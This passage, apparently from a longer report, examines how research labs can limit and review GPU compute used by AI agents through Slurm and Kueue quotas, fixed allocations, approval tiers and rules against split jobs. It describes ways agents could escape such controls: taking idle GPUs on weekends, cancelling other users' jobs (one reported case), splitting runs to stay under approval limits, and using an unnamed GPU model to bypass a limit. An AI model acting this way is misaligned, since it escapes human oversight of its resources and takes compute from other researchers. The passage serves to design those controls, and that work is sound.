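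How much this matters depends on how often the cluster has idle GPUs. Ai2 has two or three requests for every GPU, so a share there probably works almost like a cap most of the time, and the same may be true at a busy AI company. But even on a full cluster, many GPUs can suddenly become free. If a 600-GPU training run crashes at 2 a.m. and only the agents have jobs waiting, they can use 4,200 GPU-hours by 9 a.m., which is half their weekly share.

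### Hard quotas

A hard quota caps what a group may hold, even when no one else wants the remaining capacity. With a quota of 50 GPUs, the agents can use 2,400 GPU-hours over the same two days instead of 48,000. The other 950 GPUs stay idle, which wastes $114,000 of compute at the $2.50 per GPU-hour that Jaffe and Sherburn used in *TasteVal*. A lab that does this every quiet weekend pays a lot to limit its agents' unreviewed compute, and the managers responsible for the cluster's utilisation will object.

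The quota also restricts some sensible work. An agent can train on 50 GPUs for seven days, but it can't run a two-hour test on 60 GPUs, even if it has used nothing all week. BYU HPC describes a Slurm limit that deals with this by counting time as well as processors. The scheduler multiplies each running job's processors by the time the job has left and keeps the group's total below a ceiling. As jobs approach their end, the total falls and new jobs can start.

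Applied to GPUs with a ceiling of 1,200 GPU-hours, this would let the agents run a three-hour job on 400 GPUs or a 24-hour job on 50. The follow-up experiment on 40 GPUs for two days would need 1,920 GPU-hours and could not start. The ceiling caps the size of a single job and how much compute the agents' running jobs can still use if a person stops them from submitting more. It does not limit the week's total, because the agents could keep all 1,000 GPUs busy with one-hour jobs until Monday and never have more than 1,000 GPU-hours outstanding. A lab that wants to limit both the total and the size of jobs needs this ceiling and a quota on GPUs.

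### Borrowing idle GPUs

Quotas appeal to human teams mostly because they guarantee access. A team with a quota of 50 GPUs knows it can have them. Many clusters keep that guarantee but lend out whatever the owner isn't using. *No Idle GPUs* (Kafonek and Dorsey, 2026) describes how Runway, which trains video-generation models, does this with Kueue, an open-source program that queues jobs and decides when they may start. Runway increased its GPU utilisation by more than 20 percentage points while keeping each team's guarantee.

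Each important team or project at Runway has a reserved queue with a fixed number of GPUs, and these queues can't borrow more. A shared default queue has few GPUs of its own but can borrow any that the reserved queues leave idle. In Kafonek and Dorsey's example, one team uses 64 of its 80 GPUs, a second uses 24 of 40, and a third uses none of its 32. The default queue can borrow the 64 idle GPUs.

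When an owner wants its GPUs back, Kueue stops jobs in the default queue, starting with those of the lowest priority and, among jobs of equal priority, those that have been running for the shortest time. Freeing enough GPUs for the owner's job to start can take 20 to 30 minutes, because programs need time to shut down and one preemption can lead to others. Jobs in the default queue have to save their progress often so that they can resume later.

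The default queue seems to suit agents, because their pilots are short and easy to restart and no person is waiting at a screen for the result. But if the agents had 50 GPUs of their own and could borrow the rest, they could again take the other 950 on the empty weekend and use 48,000 GPU-hours. Preemption protects the owners of the GPUs, but it wouldn't limit the agents while the owners are away. When the owners come back, reclaiming the 950 GPUs could take half an hour, and they would lose 475 GPU-hours.

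The supply of idle GPUs can also be largest when the fewest people are watching. Runway's *Borrowing the Night* describes how the company moves GPUs on a schedule from serving customers during the day to research at night and on weekends. Each move takes 20 to 60 minutes. This is a sensible use of expensive hardware and gives human researchers close to free compute, but it would also increase how much agents with unlimited borrowing could use over a weekend.

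A limit on borrowing is the obvious compromise. Kueue has a setting for this, which Runway sets to zero for its reserved queues. If the agents could borrow at most 50 GPUs on top of their own 50, they could use up to 4,800 GPU-hours over the two days, a tenth of what unlimited borrowing allows. Most of the lab's GPUs would still sit idle on an empty weekend. How high to set the limit depends on how much an idle GPU-hour costs the lab compared with an unreviewed one, and nobody has published a figure for the cost of an unreviewed GPU-hour.

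To stop agents immediately, a manager has to cancel their jobs as well as lower their quota. Kafonek and Dorsey note that when Runway cuts a queue's quota, running jobs continue, and Kueue corrects the imbalance only when new jobs require it. A manager who sets the agents' quota to zero on Friday evening may therefore find their jobs still running on Saturday. Kueue also doesn't account for some programs that use GPUs, including certain debugging tools, so an agent that can start one could use GPUs outside its quota.

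### Dividing the spare GPUs between agents and people

NVIDIA's *Ensuring Balanced GPU Allocation in Kubernetes Clusters with Time-Based Fairshare* explains how a common rule for choosing between groups that want to borrow spare GPUs can favour a group that submits small jobs all day. The scheduler first gives every group its guaranteed quota, then divides the remaining GPUs according to weights. If it ignores past usage, a constant stream of small jobs can keep taking the spare GPUs before enough are free for a large job to start.

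NVIDIA gives the example of a 100-GPU cluster where a language-model team is guaranteed 30 GPUs, a vision team is guaranteed 20, and the two share the other 50 equally. The language-model team uses 10 of its guaranteed GPUs to serve customers and wants to run a 60-GPU training job, which would take its other 20 and 40 of the shared ones. That exceeds its 25-GPU half of the shared pool, so the job can't start while the vision team has jobs queued. Because the vision team always has jobs queued, the training job keeps waiting.

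Time-based fair share also takes past use into account, over a week by default. The vision team has been using the shared GPUs heavily, so the scheduler lowers that team's weight and raises the other team's until the 60-GPU job can run. If the job runs for long enough, the teams end up taking turns. NVIDIA showed this in a simulation, which illustrates the rule but doesn't measure how well it works on a real cluster.

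The vision team's place could be taken by 200 agent jobs a day, and the language-model team's by a researcher who needs a large run once a month. If the scheduler kept no record of past use, the agents could keep that researcher waiting indefinitely without breaking any rule. Time-based fair share uses such a record to give the researcher a turn, which is a strong reason for a lab to adopt it when introducing agents. It still doesn't cap what the agents use when nobody is waiting, and NVIDIA designed it so that teams aren't penalized for having used GPUs that would otherwise have been idle.

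These features are easy to obtain. KAI, the scheduler in NVIDIA's Run:ai platform, is open source, and NVIDIA (2026) open-sourced the rest on 13 October. KAI also applies dominant resource fairness across its queues, according to Saturn Cloud's *KAI Scheduler*.

### What the agents could use in a week

For the example group, with one review a week, the answers to the four questions are:

| | 5 percent share only | Hard quota of 50 GPUs | Quota of 50 GPUs with unlimited borrowing |
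|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours before a person looks, busy cluster | about 8,400 | 8,400 | 8,400 |
| GPU-hours before a person looks, empty cluster | 168,000 | 8,400 | 168,000 |
| GPUs at once | 1,000 | 50 | 1,000, but owners can reclaim 950 |
| Largest job | 1,000 GPUs for a week | 50 GPUs for a week | 1,000 GPUs until an owner needs some back |
| Time until someone looks | no limit | no limit | no limit |

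The busy-cluster figure for a share is an average over time, and it assumes that everyone else always has jobs waiting that fit the free GPUs. The largest job sizes assume that a job can run for a week. With a 24-hour limit per job, the largest job under the hard quota falls from 8,400 GPU-hours to 1,200, although an agent that saves its progress could continue the training run in a new job the next day.

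None of these arrangements requires anyone to carry out a review. The weekly review is an assumption, and the quota renews whether or not it happens. If the reviewer skips a week, the hard quota allows 16,800 GPU-hours before the next review. Slurm can turn a share into an allocation that runs out by stopping the decay of recorded usage and clearing the record at fixed intervals. SchedMD describes this as the way to enforce hard limits on time used.

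### Agents that can cancel other people's jobs

Shares and quotas only work if users can't interfere with each other's jobs. On a crowded cluster, an agent whose job is queued can wait, ask for fewer GPUs, or cancel the jobs ahead of it. In June 2026, one user reported that a coding agent had cancelled other people's jobs, though a single anecdote doesn't show how often this happens.

Ordinary permissions should prevent an agent from cancelling other users' jobs, because schedulers normally let users cancel only their own. Slurm similarly lets users lower the priority of their own jobs but allows only privileged users to raise it, according to SchedMD. But an agent often runs with the permissions of the person who started it. If that person administers the cluster, the agent may be able to cancel any job on it, and perhaps also change the shares.

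If all the agents share a single login, each could cancel the others' jobs, which is a smaller version of the same problem. Separate logins under one account avoid this, and all the agents' usage still counts toward the same 5 percent.

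## The case for fixed allocations that run out

An allocation is a fixed amount of compute for a set period, and agents that use it up have to ask a person for more. A standing quota, by contrast, refills whether or not anyone has looked at the work. Supercomputing centres have granted allocations for decades, mostly to scientists who pay nothing for them. The centres' rules and some of the problems they ran into are public.

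### Units and exchange rates

A common unit is the node-hour, one machine in the cluster held for one hour. A node-hour usually equals several GPU-hours because most nodes contain several GPUs. Some centres instead count in service units, whose definition differs from cluster to cluster.

A programme that covers many machines needs a common unit for allocations. ACCESS, which gives US researchers time on computers at many institutions, uses credits, as described in its *Credit Exchange and Calculator*. One credit is worth about an hour on one processor core, and a GPU-hour requires more credits because it delivers more computing. Each machine has a fixed exchange rate, and its operator can refuse an exchange if the machine is too busy or doesn't suit the work.

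Different generations of GPU need exchange rates too. Jefferson Lab, a US physics laboratory, deducted two GPU-hours for each hour on a GPU twice as fast as its reference model, according to its *Allocations & fair share*, which dates from an older generation of hardware. If an AI lab deducted the same amount for old and new GPUs, the agents would have an incentive to wait for the new ones. A grant could then cover twice as much training as the manager who approved it intended.

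### Applying for a grant

At ACCESS, larger grants need fuller proposals. The ceilings below come from ACCESS's *Use credits* and the paperwork from ACCESS's *Prepare Requests*.

| Level | Most credits | What the applicant writes about the work |
|---|---|---|
| Explore | 400,000 | a summary |
| Discover | 1,500,000 | one page |
| Accelerate | 3,000,000 | three pages, for a review panel |
| Maximize | none; grants are in each machine's own units | up to ten pages, plus up to five on the code's performance and costs |

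Reviewers judge whether the methods suit the question, whether the planned experiments are necessary and sufficient, and whether the project would use the machine efficiently. They cut or refuse Maximize requests mainly because the case for the amount is weak. But in one Maximize round, ACCESS (2024) gave 90 projects more than 4 million GPU-hours and nearly 1.6 billion CPU-hours, and the average project got 90 percent of what it had asked for. Having to write the request probably creates much of the discipline.

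INCITE, the US Department of Energy's programme for very large projects, is more selective. Applicants for 2026 asked for more than 141 million node-hours in total, and the programme accepted 75 of their 143 proposals (INCITE, 2025). Panels of scientists assessed the proposals over four months, and the computing centres checked whether each project was technically ready for the machines. One of the larger awards gave a drug-discovery project 1.3 million node-hours. For 2027, INCITE planned to give out up to 60 percent of the available time on Frontier and Aurora, two of the country's largest supercomputers. It expected most awards to be between 500,000 and 2 million node-hours per machine, for projects lasting one to three years.

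These timetables are far too slow for agents. ACCESS takes Maximize requests twice a year. The next window runs from 15 December 2026 to 31 January 2027, and the compute becomes available on 1 April. An agent that runs eight three-hour experiments a day could run 480 between the close of the window and the start of the grant. A lab would have to answer its agents' requests within a day or so.

The sliding scale of paperwork is easier to copy, but it may not work the same way with agents. Writing ten pages is tedious for a scientist, which discourages inflated requests. An agent can write ten pages in a few minutes and ask for the largest grant every time. The only scarce resource left is the proposal reader's time, so a lab might do better to set a maximum length than a minimum.

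### Running out as a reason to talk

The best argument for allocations is that if a busy manager forgets to renew one, the agents stop and somebody will soon ask why. Under a quota, the agents keep running even when the manager forgets the weekly review.

The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF), which operates Frontier, applies the same pressure between renewals. Projects must submit a progress report every quarter. If a report is one month late, OLCF suspends the project's job submissions, and if it is three months late, OLCF suspends all project members' logins.

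Agents' demand could also grow quickly, and an allocation would make that visible. Suppose a lab grants its agents 13 weeks of compute at their current rate of use, and their use then doubles every month, as spending on coding agents at OpenAI roughly did. The grant would run out after about seven weeks, and the manager would have to decide whether the growth was worth paying for. Under a quota, the growth would only lengthen the agents' queue, which a manager could easily overlook.

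Renewal is also a natural time to ask what the last grant bought. A project with a multi-year INCITE award has to apply again each year. INCITE's *Renewal Preparation Instructions for Authors* set out what the report must cover, in at most 14 pages:

- the percentage of the allocation used so far, and the expected use for the rest of the year
- the distribution of job sizes
- which results came from which compute, where the project can tell
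- progress against the original milestones
- plans for next year, with the compute each milestone needs

Experts then decide whether the project continues and how much compute it gets. INCITE doesn't extend projects past their approved term, so a team that wants to continue has to write a new proposal. But ACCESS lets teams request an extension within 90 days of a project's end date if they justify it, according to the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center.

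A lab could ask its agents for the same information. Reviewing 13 weeks of the example group's jobs one by one would take a person 910 hours. Reading a page of results and a chart of job sizes would take much less time, and the reviewer would see at once if a third of the grant had gone to a training run that nobody had asked for. The reviewer could then refuse the next grant, but it would be too late to stop the run.

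The report's reliability also depends on who writes it. If the agents do, the lab should take the GPU-hours and job sizes from the scheduler's records, and a person should check a few of the results against the jobs that produced them.

### Allocations that don't stop anyone

At many centres, a project that has used up its allocation can still run jobs. Jefferson Lab, for example, tracks each project's use over the year, and its staff adjust the projects' fair shares about once a month instead of having Slurm enforce the limit. A project with no time left gets such low priority that it can run almost nothing while projects with time remaining have jobs in the queue.

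The National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), a US energy laboratory, similarly runs jobs at normal priority until the project exceeds its allocation, and at very low priority after that (*Allocation and User Account Policies*). The size of the allocation also determines the project's fair share, which NLR recalculated every quarter as of 2021 (*Slurm Fairshare Refresher*). Australia's Pawsey centre moves most projects that exhaust a quarterly allocation to low priority until the next quarter (*Jobs Are in Queue for a Long Time*).

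The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF) is more generous to large jobs. During the first 11 months of the year, ALCF's *Queue and Scheduling Policy* lets an INCITE project with no time left run jobs at regular priority if they use at least 20 percent of the machine, until the project reaches 125 percent of its allocation. Smaller jobs go to a low-priority queue. This suits Argonne, which built its machines for very large jobs, but an AI lab would want the opposite for its agents.

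Centres let projects exceed their allocations because an idle supercomputer costs almost as much as a busy one. NSC, a Swedish centre, gives this reason in *The hard limit for how much computing time a project may use*. It eventually had to cap usage at 1.5 times the allocation, mainly because of what it calls the "weekend" effect. A low-priority project could start many seven-day jobs on a quiet Sunday evening and keep other people off the machine for most of the week. If enough nodes are idle, NSC still lets blocked projects run jobs shorter than 24 hours. This happens a handful of times a year, in periods such as summer, Christmas and long weekends.

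For a lab with agents, those are the worst times to relax a limit. A soft limit, like a fair share, doesn't restrict agents at all when the cluster is empty. When the cluster is busy, it may not lead to a conversation, because an agent can leave its jobs in the queue until Saturday, while a scientist with a deadline will complain about low priority and ask for more time.

### How Slurm can enforce a hard limit

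Slurm can stop a project completely with a setting called GrpTRESMins, which caps the total processor or GPU time that a group's past and present jobs can use. SchedMD's *Resource Limits* describes two ways of applying the cap. In the ordinary mode, Slurm starts jobs as long as the group is under its limit and kills all of them when the group reaches it, even if a training run is an hour from finishing. In "safe" mode, Slurm starts a job only if the group has enough time left under the cap for the job to finish.

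By default, however, recorded usage decays under this limit as it does in the fair-share calculation, so the grant gradually refills. Suppose a lab sets a limit of 109,200 GPU-hours, which is 13 weeks of the agents' 5 percent share, and keeps Slurm's default half-life of seven days. On an idle cluster, the agents would reach the limit after about six days. From then on, about 10,800 GPU-hours of recorded usage would decay each day, and the agents could use that much again. Over the 13 weeks they could use about 1.06 million GPU-hours, nearly ten times the grant.

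A lab can prevent this in two ways. It can follow SchedMD's suggestion for hard limits, which is to turn off decay and clear the usage record regularly, but that affects everyone on the cluster, and the agents would get a new grant each time without having to ask anyone. For this purpose, it is better to put the agents' jobs in their own service class, which Slurm calls a QOS, and mark it "NoDecay". If the lab leaves automatic clearing off, the agents' recorded usage only goes up, and once they reach the limit they can't continue until a person gives them more.

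Slurm doesn't enforce any of these limits until an administrator turns enforcement on. Even then, if a limit names a particular GPU model, a job that asks for "two GPUs" without naming a model can get that model without the limit applying. An agent might bypass the limit this way by accident. SchedMD recommends a script that rejects such requests.

### Thirteen weeks on the example cluster

Suppose the lab gives its agents all 109,200 GPU-hours on the first day, with a hard limit and no decay. If they have the cluster to themselves, they can use everything in about four and a half days, more than 12 weeks before the renewal date. They might immediately ask for more, which would prompt an early review, but only after the whole grant is gone. Or they might sit idle until the renewal, and nobody would review the work for three months. The renewal date alone therefore does little to ensure that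 someone reviews the work close to when the compute is used.

Instalments help if a person has to release each one. ACCESS issues half of a project's credits at the start and the other half after a progress report. Under the same rule, the agents could use at most 54,600 GPU-hours before their first report. Weekly instalments would lower that limit to 8,400 GPU-hours, but would require 13 short reviews a quarter instead of one long review.

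Automatic instalments are much weaker. They spread the use out over time, but the agents can still use all 109,200 GPU-hours without anyone looking. The agents can also use two instalments back to back. Slurm's weekly reset comes at midnight between Saturday and Sunday, so agents that had saved their instalment could start using it at 3:36 p.m. on Saturday, get a new one at midnight, and finish that by 8:24 on Sunday morning. They would have used 16,800 GPU-hours in under 17 hours on a weekend. If unused instalments roll over, the burst could be even larger.

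A cap on the number of GPUs agents can hold at once limits how fast they can work. The University of Kentucky's *Constraints on Allocations* describes similar limits for human users, who can't necessarily use a whole allocation at one time and whose jobs have to finish sooner if they need more nodes. With a cap of 50 GPUs, the agents would need all 13 weeks to spend their grant, so the cap would be the main limit on their work and the grant would only make them stop at the end. With a cap of 100 GPUs, they could work at twice their average rate for six and a half weeks, or save compute in one week for a larger experiment in the next.

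With a hard limit, no decay, no rollover and an otherwise idle cluster, the four questions have these answers:

| | Whole grant at the start | Weekly instalments, automatic | Weekly instalments, released by a person | Released by a person, cap of 100 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours before a person looks | 109,200 | 109,200 | 8,400 | 8,400 |
| GPUs at once | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Largest job | 1,000 GPUs for 4.5 days | 1,000 GPUs for 8.4 hours | 1,000 GPUs for 8.4 hours | 100 GPUs for 3.5 days |
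| Time until someone looks | no limit, but agents stop by week 13 | no limit, but agents stop by week 13 | no limit, but agents stop when the instalment is gone | no limit, but agents stop when the instalment is gone |

Slurm has a separate setting for each of the first three rows, but none for the last. Instalments that a person must release can also delay the research, for example by two weeks if the manager who releases them is on holiday for that long.

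### Spending before the deadline

People have a reason to waste compute that expires. MARCC, a research computing centre in Maryland, used to reset its groups' allocations every quarter. It found that groups that had hoarded hours typically tried to use many of them just before the reset. Groups that had used up their hours early had to wait for the next reset, even if the machine was idle.

Projects at NERSC use their allocations at very different rates. On 1 April 2024, 27 percent of projects were on pace to use at least 90 percent of their GPU allocation, and 7.3 percent had already used that much, according to NERSC's *Allocation Reductions*. By October, the share that had used that much had risen to 23.9 percent. Near the end of the first quarter, NERSC (2024) told users that more than half of all projects had used less than 8 percent of their time, and more than 20 percent had used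 none. A year's grant is therefore a poor predictor of what a project will use in any given month, though the low usage doesn't prove hoarding, since some teams were surely still preparing their code.

Many centres respond by taking unused time back during the year. NERSC's 2024 rule removed half the difference between planned and actual use each quarter, so a project that planned to use 2,500 node-hours and used 1,000 would lose 750. Oak Ridge can take up to 30 percent of the remaining balance from an INCITE project that has used less than 10 percent of its allocation by 1 May, and up to 75 percent if use is still below 10 percent on 1 September. EMSL, another US laboratory, expired unused time in blocks, but its *Lack of Use* ruled out cutting a balance below what steady use would have left.

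These rules discourage hoarding by rewarding use, which could be a mistake with agents. Under NLR's *Resource Allocation Reductions*, a project that has used between 55 and 70 percent of its planned compute loses units equal to 20 percent of the plan. Above 70 percent, it loses nothing. Suppose the example agents have a year's grant and planned to use 109,200 GPU-hours in the first quarter, but have used only 65 percent of that by the last day. They could use another 5,500 GPU-hours on anything and keep 21,840 that they would otherwise lose. On an idle cluster this would take five and a half hours. NERSC's formula has no such threshold, but each hour a project wastes still prevents the loss of half an hour.

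Advance notice of a reduction makes it easier to use up an allocation before it is cut. Project leaders in the Energy Department's ALCC programme get an email two weeks before each reduction, according to the DOE Office of Science's *Allocation Reduction Information*. This is a courtesy to scientists, who may not be able to prepare many new runs in two weeks, but in that time agents with an idle 1,000-GPU cluster could use three times as much compute as a 13-week grant provides.

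Researchers believe that low usage can also count against a project at renewal. In *NERSC AY 2026 DOE Mission Science Allocation Award*, Austregesilo (2025) told colleagues that their physics project had used only 86,000 of its 200,000 node-hours because it had made its software more efficient. The project received 50,000 for the following year, much less than it had requested, and Austregesilo assumed that the low usage was part of the reason. The new grant was nearly enough for the planned work, so the cut may have been reasonable. An agent that drew the same conclusion from its own renewals would learn to stop looking for ways to use less compute.

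MARCC chose a different remedy in 2020. Its users' hours now recharge continuously, with a half-life of about a week, because, in its words, "an allocation is a flow, not a stock". This removes the deadline and the rush before it. But a group that waits a few weeks gets nearly all its hours back without asking anyone, so using this system for agents would in effect bring back the standing share.

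A lab that wants its agents to run out of compute has a simpler way to avoid most of the final rush to use it. The lab can let unused compute lapse without reducing the next grant, and tell the agents so in their instructions. Other teams' jobs can use any GPUs that would otherwise sit idle. Capping the number of GPUs the agents can use at once limits any remaining rush. With a cap of 100, they can use at most 16,800 GPU-hours in the final week, however much compute they have left.

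## The case for spending limits that rise with rank

A manager who releases a weekly instalment of 8,400 GPU-hours to agents may not know whether they will use it for 1,400 pilots or one training run. Companies and public bodies face the same problem with money, so they usually let junior staff commit small sums and require approval from more senior people as the sum rises. A lab could similarly let agents start small jobs freely and send larger ones to a project lead, a research director or a committee for approval.

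### How organisations delegate spending

Delegation of authority starts with whoever controls the money, usually a board. At Purdue University, for example, the trustees' bylaws forbid payments without the treasurer's authorisation, and the treasurer delegates signing authority to particular positions, each with a dollar limit, according to the university's *Signature Delegation Introduction*.

| Amount | Who can give financial approval at Purdue |
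|---|---|
| $1,000 or less | no approval needed |
| $1,001 to $5,000 | account assistant or higher |
| $5,001 to $25,000 | business manager or higher |
| $25,001 to $100,000 | director or assistant director of financial affairs, or some business managers |
| $100,001 to $500,000 | senior director of financial affairs, or a vice chancellor |
| $500,001 to $1,000,000 | deputy chief financial officer or equivalent |
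| $1,000,001 to $2,000,000 | treasurer, deputy chief financial officer or equivalent |
| over $2,000,000 | the board, through the treasurer |

Staff earn this authority after a learning period that can last 6 to 12 months. The smallest purchases need no advance approval, but since August 2021 Purdue has reviewed those made with federal money every month.

Companies set higher spending limits for more senior staff. In NeuGroup's *Talking Shop* (2023), finance executives anonymously compared their companies' limits. At one company with revenue below $5 billion, vice presidents can approve up to $1 million, the chief executive or chief financial officer can approve up to $25 million, and anything larger goes to the board. At another, financial planning managers can approve amounts below $25,000 and their directors can approve up to $100,000.

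The $25 million limit applies to each expense, so it doesn't stop an executive from approving ten expenses of $20 million each. Organisations control the total with a separate budget for the period. At SPU, a US university, *Purchasing Authority Thresholds* lets the president approve any operating expense in the annual budget, but the trustees must approve that budget first.

The US government has a single limit for small purchases, the micro-purchase threshold, below which federal employees can buy under the simplest procedures, normally with a government charge card. The *Table of effective dates for MPT and SAT* lists the general threshold as $15,000 since 1 October 2025, up from $2,500 in 1994, while consumer prices only about doubled. GSA SmartPay's *Effective October 1, 2025, FAR Amendment* (2025) notes that agencies can set lower limits for their own cardholders. But the White House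 budget office has proposed raising the threshold to $100,000 over five years, according to *OMB Proposes Procurement Law Changes to Support Revolutionary FAR Overhaul*. A lab should expect similar pressure to raise its agents' limits, especially from the people who have to approve any spending above those limits.

### Separate roles, second signatures and late approval

At SPU, no one can approve a purchase they requested, whatever their role. At Purdue, someone with first-hand knowledge of the work confirms that it needs the purchase, and the business office separately checks that the cost is reasonable and that the funding source permits the purchase. Principal investigators, the scientists who lead grants, can't leave confirming the need to the business office, because its staff don't know whether a purchase would help the project.

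Very large sums may need two signatures at the same level of review. At one NeuGroup member's company, both the chief accounting officer and the chief financial officer must approve payments between $10 million and $20 million.

Organisations also need a procedure for purchases made without authority. In ratification, an official who could have approved the purchase does so afterwards. In the US government's purchasing rules, the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), *1.602-3 Ratification of unauthorized commitments* (2026) allows this only if the government benefits, the price is fair, the contract would otherwise have been proper, and money was available at the time. Agencies may not use ratification in a way that encourages more unauthorised purchases, and they can't delegate the power to ratify below the chief of the contracting office.

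Under Colorado State University's *Purchasing Manual* (2023), the university can't pay for a purchase that broke the prior-approval rule unless a senior finance official ratifies it. Employees have reason to avoid needing ratification, because state law can make them personally responsible for an unauthorised purchase, according to Red Rocks Community College's *Purchasing Handbook* (2024).

A lab could enforce compute limits by withholding results, since refusing to pay doesn't work once the GPU-hours have been used. If an agent trained a model without the necessary approval, the lab could lock the model's files until somebody with the right authority had reviewed the run. The agent would then gain little by going ahead without asking.

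### Saving senior attention for the largest jobs

Supporters of rising limits argue that senior people have little time and should use it on the few commitments that matter most. A research director who reviews a six-GPU-hour pilot has less time to review a run that will occupy 150 GPUs for a week. The director also probably knows less about the pilot than the project lead does.

A lab with the example cluster of 1,000 GPUs might adopt the limits below. Suppose its agents can now request any of the cluster's compute, and their requests fill the cluster. In a normal week they run the same 1,400 small jobs of 6 GPU-hours each as before, plus 157 larger ones.

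| Job size in GPU-hours | Who decides | Jobs per week | Share of jobs | GPU-hours per week | Share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 50 | the agent | 1,400 | 89.9% | 8,400 | 5% |
| 50 to 1,000 | project lead | 140 | 9.0% | 33,600 | 20% |
| over 1,000, up to 10,000 | research director | 14 | 0.9% | 50,400 | 30% |
| over 10,000 | committee | 3 | 0.2% | 75,600 | 45% |

People would review only a tenth of the jobs, but those jobs use 95 percent of the compute. If a project lead spends 15 minutes on a request, the director half an hour, and each of five committee members an hour, the reviews take 57 person-hours a week. Spending three minutes on every one of the 1,557 jobs would take 78 person-hours. Ten project leads would each have 14 requests a week, or about three per workday, which is few enough for them to read the code.

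The distribution is invented, but GPU use on real clusters is at least as uneven. *SAKURAONE* (2026) describes a cluster of about 800 GPUs on which a Japanese project trained medical language models. Jobs on a single eight-GPU machine made up 76.9 percent of the total and used 1.8 percent of GPU time. Jobs on 17 or more machines made up 3.3 percent and used 73.3 percent. On two research clusters in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024), over 90 percent of jobs needed less than one server and together used less than 10 percent of GPU time. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) found that initial training of language models accounted for 3.2 percent of jobs on one cluster and 94 percent of its GPU time.

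People rather than agents chose most or all of those jobs, and nobody had a reason to stay below 50 GPU-hours. Agents' jobs could have a different distribution, and it could change quickly. If the number of small jobs quadrupled, as median spending on agents at OpenAI did between August and October, agents would be deciding how to use 33,600 GPU-hours a week, a fifth of the cluster, without the lab having changed any limits.

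The limits are also very low in dollar terms. At *TasteVal*'s price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, an agent could spend up to $125 on a job, and the committee would meet over anything above $25,000. A business manager at Purdue can approve $25,000 alone, and the federal micro-purchase threshold would cover 6,000 GPU-hours. So a lab that cared only about cost would set much higher limits, and a large AI company would set them much higher still. Such low limits make sense only if the lab also worries about what agents might train with the compute, and a job's size is a crude measure of that risk.

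Low limits can also cause delays. A finance executive in the NeuGroup discussion warned of "a bottleneck at the top". If the research director is away for a week, 14 jobs that account for 30 percent of the cluster's weekly compute have to wait for approval. A named deputy with the same limit could approve them instead, as long as the deputy didn't request them.

### Splitting a job to stay under the limit

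A training run of 1,000 GPU-hours needs a project lead's approval. An agent could avoid requesting it by submitting 21 jobs of 48 GPU-hours, each using eight GPUs for six hours. Each job would save the model's state in a checkpoint file, and the next job would continue from it. The whole run would take a little over five days.

An agent could split a long run into short jobs without intending to deceive anyone. If it is told to avoid delays, it may find that short jobs start immediately while long ones wait for a person. Long training runs often consist of several jobs anyway. In *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, one "job run" can include many scheduler jobs, because hardware failures and preemption interrupt the work.

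Agents may also split runs because they don't know how long training will take. On the SAKURAONE cluster, jobs that users cancelled accounted for 73.5 percent of GPU time. Users typically set a generous maximum number of training steps and stopped the run once it had converged or become unproductive. If an agent has to wait for the research director to approve a generous maximum, it has a reason to request too little and continue the run later in another job.

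Purchasing departments have dealt with this for decades. FAR's *13.003 Policy* (2026) tells federal buyers not to break a requirement into several purchases just to stay under a threshold. The US Army's card rules, in *14-5. Split Purchases*, define the requirement as the total quantity and price known at the time of purchase. Someone who knows on Monday that they need ten items can't buy five that day and five on Tuesday to stay under the limit. Several cardholders under one supervisor can also split a purchase by buying similar items within a short time.

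Other rules put more of the burden on the buyer. Oklahoma also counts it as a split when an agency knew how much it needed but didn't combine the purchases, and employees can lose their jobs for splitting purchases to evade the rules. Under LSU's *Split Purchasing* (2021), departments that split invoices may lose their purchasing authority. A lab can easily apply the equivalent penalty by lowering an agent's limit to zero.

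Intent is usually the hardest part to prove. Colorado's rule, in the Office of the State Controller's *Split Purchases* (2008), covers orders within a 12-month period that an employee splits to avoid a state contract or purchase order. It presumes intent if either of two kinds of evidence exists when the first purchase is made:

- a written or spoken admission
- credible evidence that the parties already expected further purchases, and would normally have combined them

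Colorado gives the example of an employee who knows that an agency needs two $3,500 computers within a month. The $7,000 total exceeded the $5,000 limit at the time, so ordering them separately without a purchase order was a violation, whatever the employee's motive.

An agent's files could contain both kinds of evidence. Its written reasoning might include an admission, though a lab shouldn't count on finding one. The training settings are more useful. If they specify 21,000 training steps and the first job covers only 1,000, the agent had already planned the other 20 jobs when it submitted the first.

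### Adding up related jobs

A lab could turn Colorado's second test into a rule that its software applies before each job starts:

1. Find the related jobs. These are jobs in the same plan, jobs that load each other's checkpoints, and jobs that run the same code with different settings.
2. Add the GPU-hours that those jobs have used in the last seven days to the most that any running or waiting ones could still use.
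3. Add the new job's maximum.
4. Use the total to decide who must approve the new job.

In symbols, the total is

*A* = *r* + Σ(*u*ᵢ + *o*ᵢ)

where *r* is the most the new job could use, *u*ᵢ is what related job *i* has used in the last seven days, and *o*ᵢ is the most it could still use. The first 48 GPU-hour job has a total of 48 and can start. The second has a total of 96, so it goes to the project lead.

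The lead could then approve the whole run up to 1,000 GPU-hours, and the agent wouldn't have to ask again for each job. Similarly, SPU staff with an approved purchase order don't need further approval for the payments under it. Since 21 jobs of 48 GPU-hours each come to 1,008, the agent would have to shorten the last job or go to the research director.

If the software counted only the GPU-hours used in the last 24 hours, an agent could run one 48 GPU-hour job a day and finish in three weeks without asking anyone. A seven-day period would limit it to one such job a week, but it would still finish eventually. For jobs that continue from the same checkpoint, the lab should therefore count all the GPU-hours ever used to train the model. A rolling period makes more sense for separate experiments that happen to use the same code.

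The lab also has to add up related jobs from all the agents on a project, as the Army does with purchases by cardholders under one supervisor. Otherwise 21 agents could each run one piece of a job that exceeds the limit.

Recognising related jobs is the weak point. *Horizontally Fused Training Array* (2021) analysed 51,338 jobs on a research cluster and classed jobs as repetitive if the same user submitted them within 60 seconds with very similar names. That worked for people who weren't trying to hide that their jobs were related. It would miss an agent's related jobs if the agent waited 61 seconds between them or gave them different names, which it might do for ordinary reasons. Records of which files a job reads are harder to get around, because a job can't continue a training run without loading the run's checkpoint.

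### Honest sweeps

Researchers often run the same program many times with different settings to find which work best. Such a sweep can look exactly like a split job in the scheduler's records. *Themis* (2019) examined 85 machine-learning projects that used automatic sweep software and found a median of 75 jobs per project. Of 11 heavy users interviewed for *Horizontally Fused Training Array*, seven said repetitive single-GPU training made up more than half their jobs, and for four of them it was over 95 percent.

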